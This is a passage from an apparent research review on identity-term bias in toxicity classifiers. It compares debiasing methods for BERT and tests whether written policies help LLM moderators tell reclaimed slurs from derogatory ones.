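The result is less impressive on a second collection, of tweets with many kinds of target. The subgroup AUC on Dixon and colleagues' templates rose from 0.69 to 0.74, so the model got better at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones. But its F1 scores on the same templates imply that it flagged roughly nine in ten of the harmless sentences, compared with about a quarter for ordinary BERT. These estimates are rough because the scores are averages over several runs. A site that used the model's own cutoff could have blocked far more posts like "I am a gay man" after the repair than before.

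Attanasio and colleagues also used entropy to list the words for which ordinary BERT uses the narrowest context. They call these the terms most likely to induce bias. For the second collection, the top ten are seven slurs or outdated names for groups, one swear word, and "shut" and "okay". For the misogyny tweets, the list is mostly sexual insults and swear words, plus "girls", "trying" and a few others. Neither list includes "gay" or "Muslim".

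A method without a list therefore can't tell a slur from an identity term. Entropy measures how narrowly the model reads a word, and BERT seems to read a word most narrowly when nearly all the training examples containing it have the same label. The N-word tops the second list, but 92% of the tweets containing it were hateful, and most people would call the model's link between the word and toxicity correct.

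The method still depends on the value judgement that a model should interpret every word in context, whether it is a slur or the name of a religion. That is close to Gardner and colleagues' standard for language understanding. It suits a forum that allows reclaimed slurs and reports of abuse, but not one that bans a slur outright. The measure of success also depends on the word list, because the researchers calculate bias scores from templates filled with identity terms. If the templates had contained slurs labelled toxic in every sentence, more attention to context might have counted as a fault.

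Other researchers have used a word list to decide which associations to keep. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) looked for the words behind a classifier's mistakes on tweets and excluded everything in a hate speech lexicon, on the grounds that such words do indicate toxicity. That left "you", "the" and several punctuation marks, among others. This is the usual distinction between bias and correct associations, and the lexicon's compilers had already made it.

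Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, separated spurious from authentic associations across four platforms and found that different spurious associations need different treatment. According to Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Ramponi and Tonelli sorted the 200 highest-ranked words by hand. Schäfer and colleagues tried to automate that step by masking any word strongly associated with comments about a particular group. The program masked 751 words, including "world" and "europe", and F1 for toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.55.

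Their own method uses labels for which groups a comment mentions. It trains the model to recognise that a comment names some group while making it harder to recover which one. F1 stayed at 0.63 to 0.64, and the repaired models generalised better to groups missing from the training data. The method treats an insult as equally toxic whichever group it names. That is sensible for "Women are disgusting" and "Men are disgusting", but it works poorly for "That's so gay", which is an insult only because of the group it names.

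### Putting the rule in the prompt

Language models that read a written policy seem to avoid much of this trouble, since a policy can state that the name of a group is acceptable and a slur is not. But they may still carry older associations. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) used labelled toxic comments to make GPT-2 produce less abuse. Measured by perplexity, which is higher the less likely a model finds the text, one method made the model 2.1 times worse at predicting harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 times worse at predicting harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

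*Alignment Inertia* (2026) tests models with policies that differ on whether a slur alone justifies removal. One policy allows slurs unless the writer means to dehumanise people, and another removes every slur "regardless of intent". The desired sufficiency of a slur is therefore low under the first policy and 1 under the second, and changing it takes a few words in the policy instead of a new training run. *GMP* (2026) similarly has models judge posts by rules that a user supplies, starting from the principle that speech is allowed by default.

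Neither of the two policies in *Alignment Inertia* specifies which words are slurs, so how a model classifies a word depends on its training. Under the second policy, this would apply to "queer" and "cis". A policy can also leave open what counts as an attack. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares written instructions with sample posts as ways of conveying a policy. In one of its examples, the model Gemma 4 classified a vulgar remark about a central figure of Christianity as an attack on people for their religion. Many moderators would distinguish insulting a religious figure from insulting believers.

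Even a clear sentence about slurs may not have the intended effect. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. If the model could recognise reclaimed uses, its scores for them should have fallen while its scores for derogatory uses stayed the same. Both fell:

| Posts | Average change, reclaimed uses | Average change, derogatory uses |
|---|---|---|
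| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| "B\*tch" | −0.02 | −0.05 |

For the N-word, the new sentence had almost the same effect as raising the threshold, which lets through more friendly posts and more abuse together. For "b\*tch", it helped abusive posts slightly more than friendly ones. The overall averages imply that it worked much better for the f-slur, with a large drop for reclaimed uses and little change for derogatory ones, so it may have worked roughly as intended for one of the three slurs.

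ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This was still below the 0.74 that a model would have scored by allowing every post, since about 59% of the posts were reclaimed. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to the general drop in scores and warn that the model became more likely to miss real abuse.

The researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory uses to the prompts of the other models that accept instructions. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model improved. Llama 3 and WildChat got worse, and most of the labels they changed had been right. The researchers could not adjust LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard in this way because these models produce fixed kinds of output, so a site that uses either has no quick way to correct how it treats reclaimed slurs.

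The definitions changed the models' explanations more consistently than their decisions. Words from the definition of reclaimed use even appeared in explanations of why a post was derogatory. When the models also had to sort each post's use of the slur into one of eight defined categories, such as quotation or sarcasm, Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 25% to 41%. WildChat's fell from 28% to 5% because it put nearly every post into three categories.

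Chance and Chang tried only one set of definitions, on older models, and other evidence on written policies is more encouraging. They cite Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), who found that models detected antisemitism better when the prompt included a policy. In Wang and Song's test, Hy4 Preview applied HateCheck's definition literally. This suggests that newer models can follow a policy closely, which makes the policy's wording more important.

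An instruction about who the writer is would not settle how to classify posts such as "Dinner with my favourite [slur]s tonight", because any such instruction will be wrong for some writers. Chance and Chang suggest that sites send these posts to human reviewers and limit automatic decisions to posts whose meaning doesn't depend on who wrote them. Most harmless uses of "gay" and "Muslim" are in the second group. For example, a reader can see that "I am a gay man" is harmless without knowing anything else about its writer.
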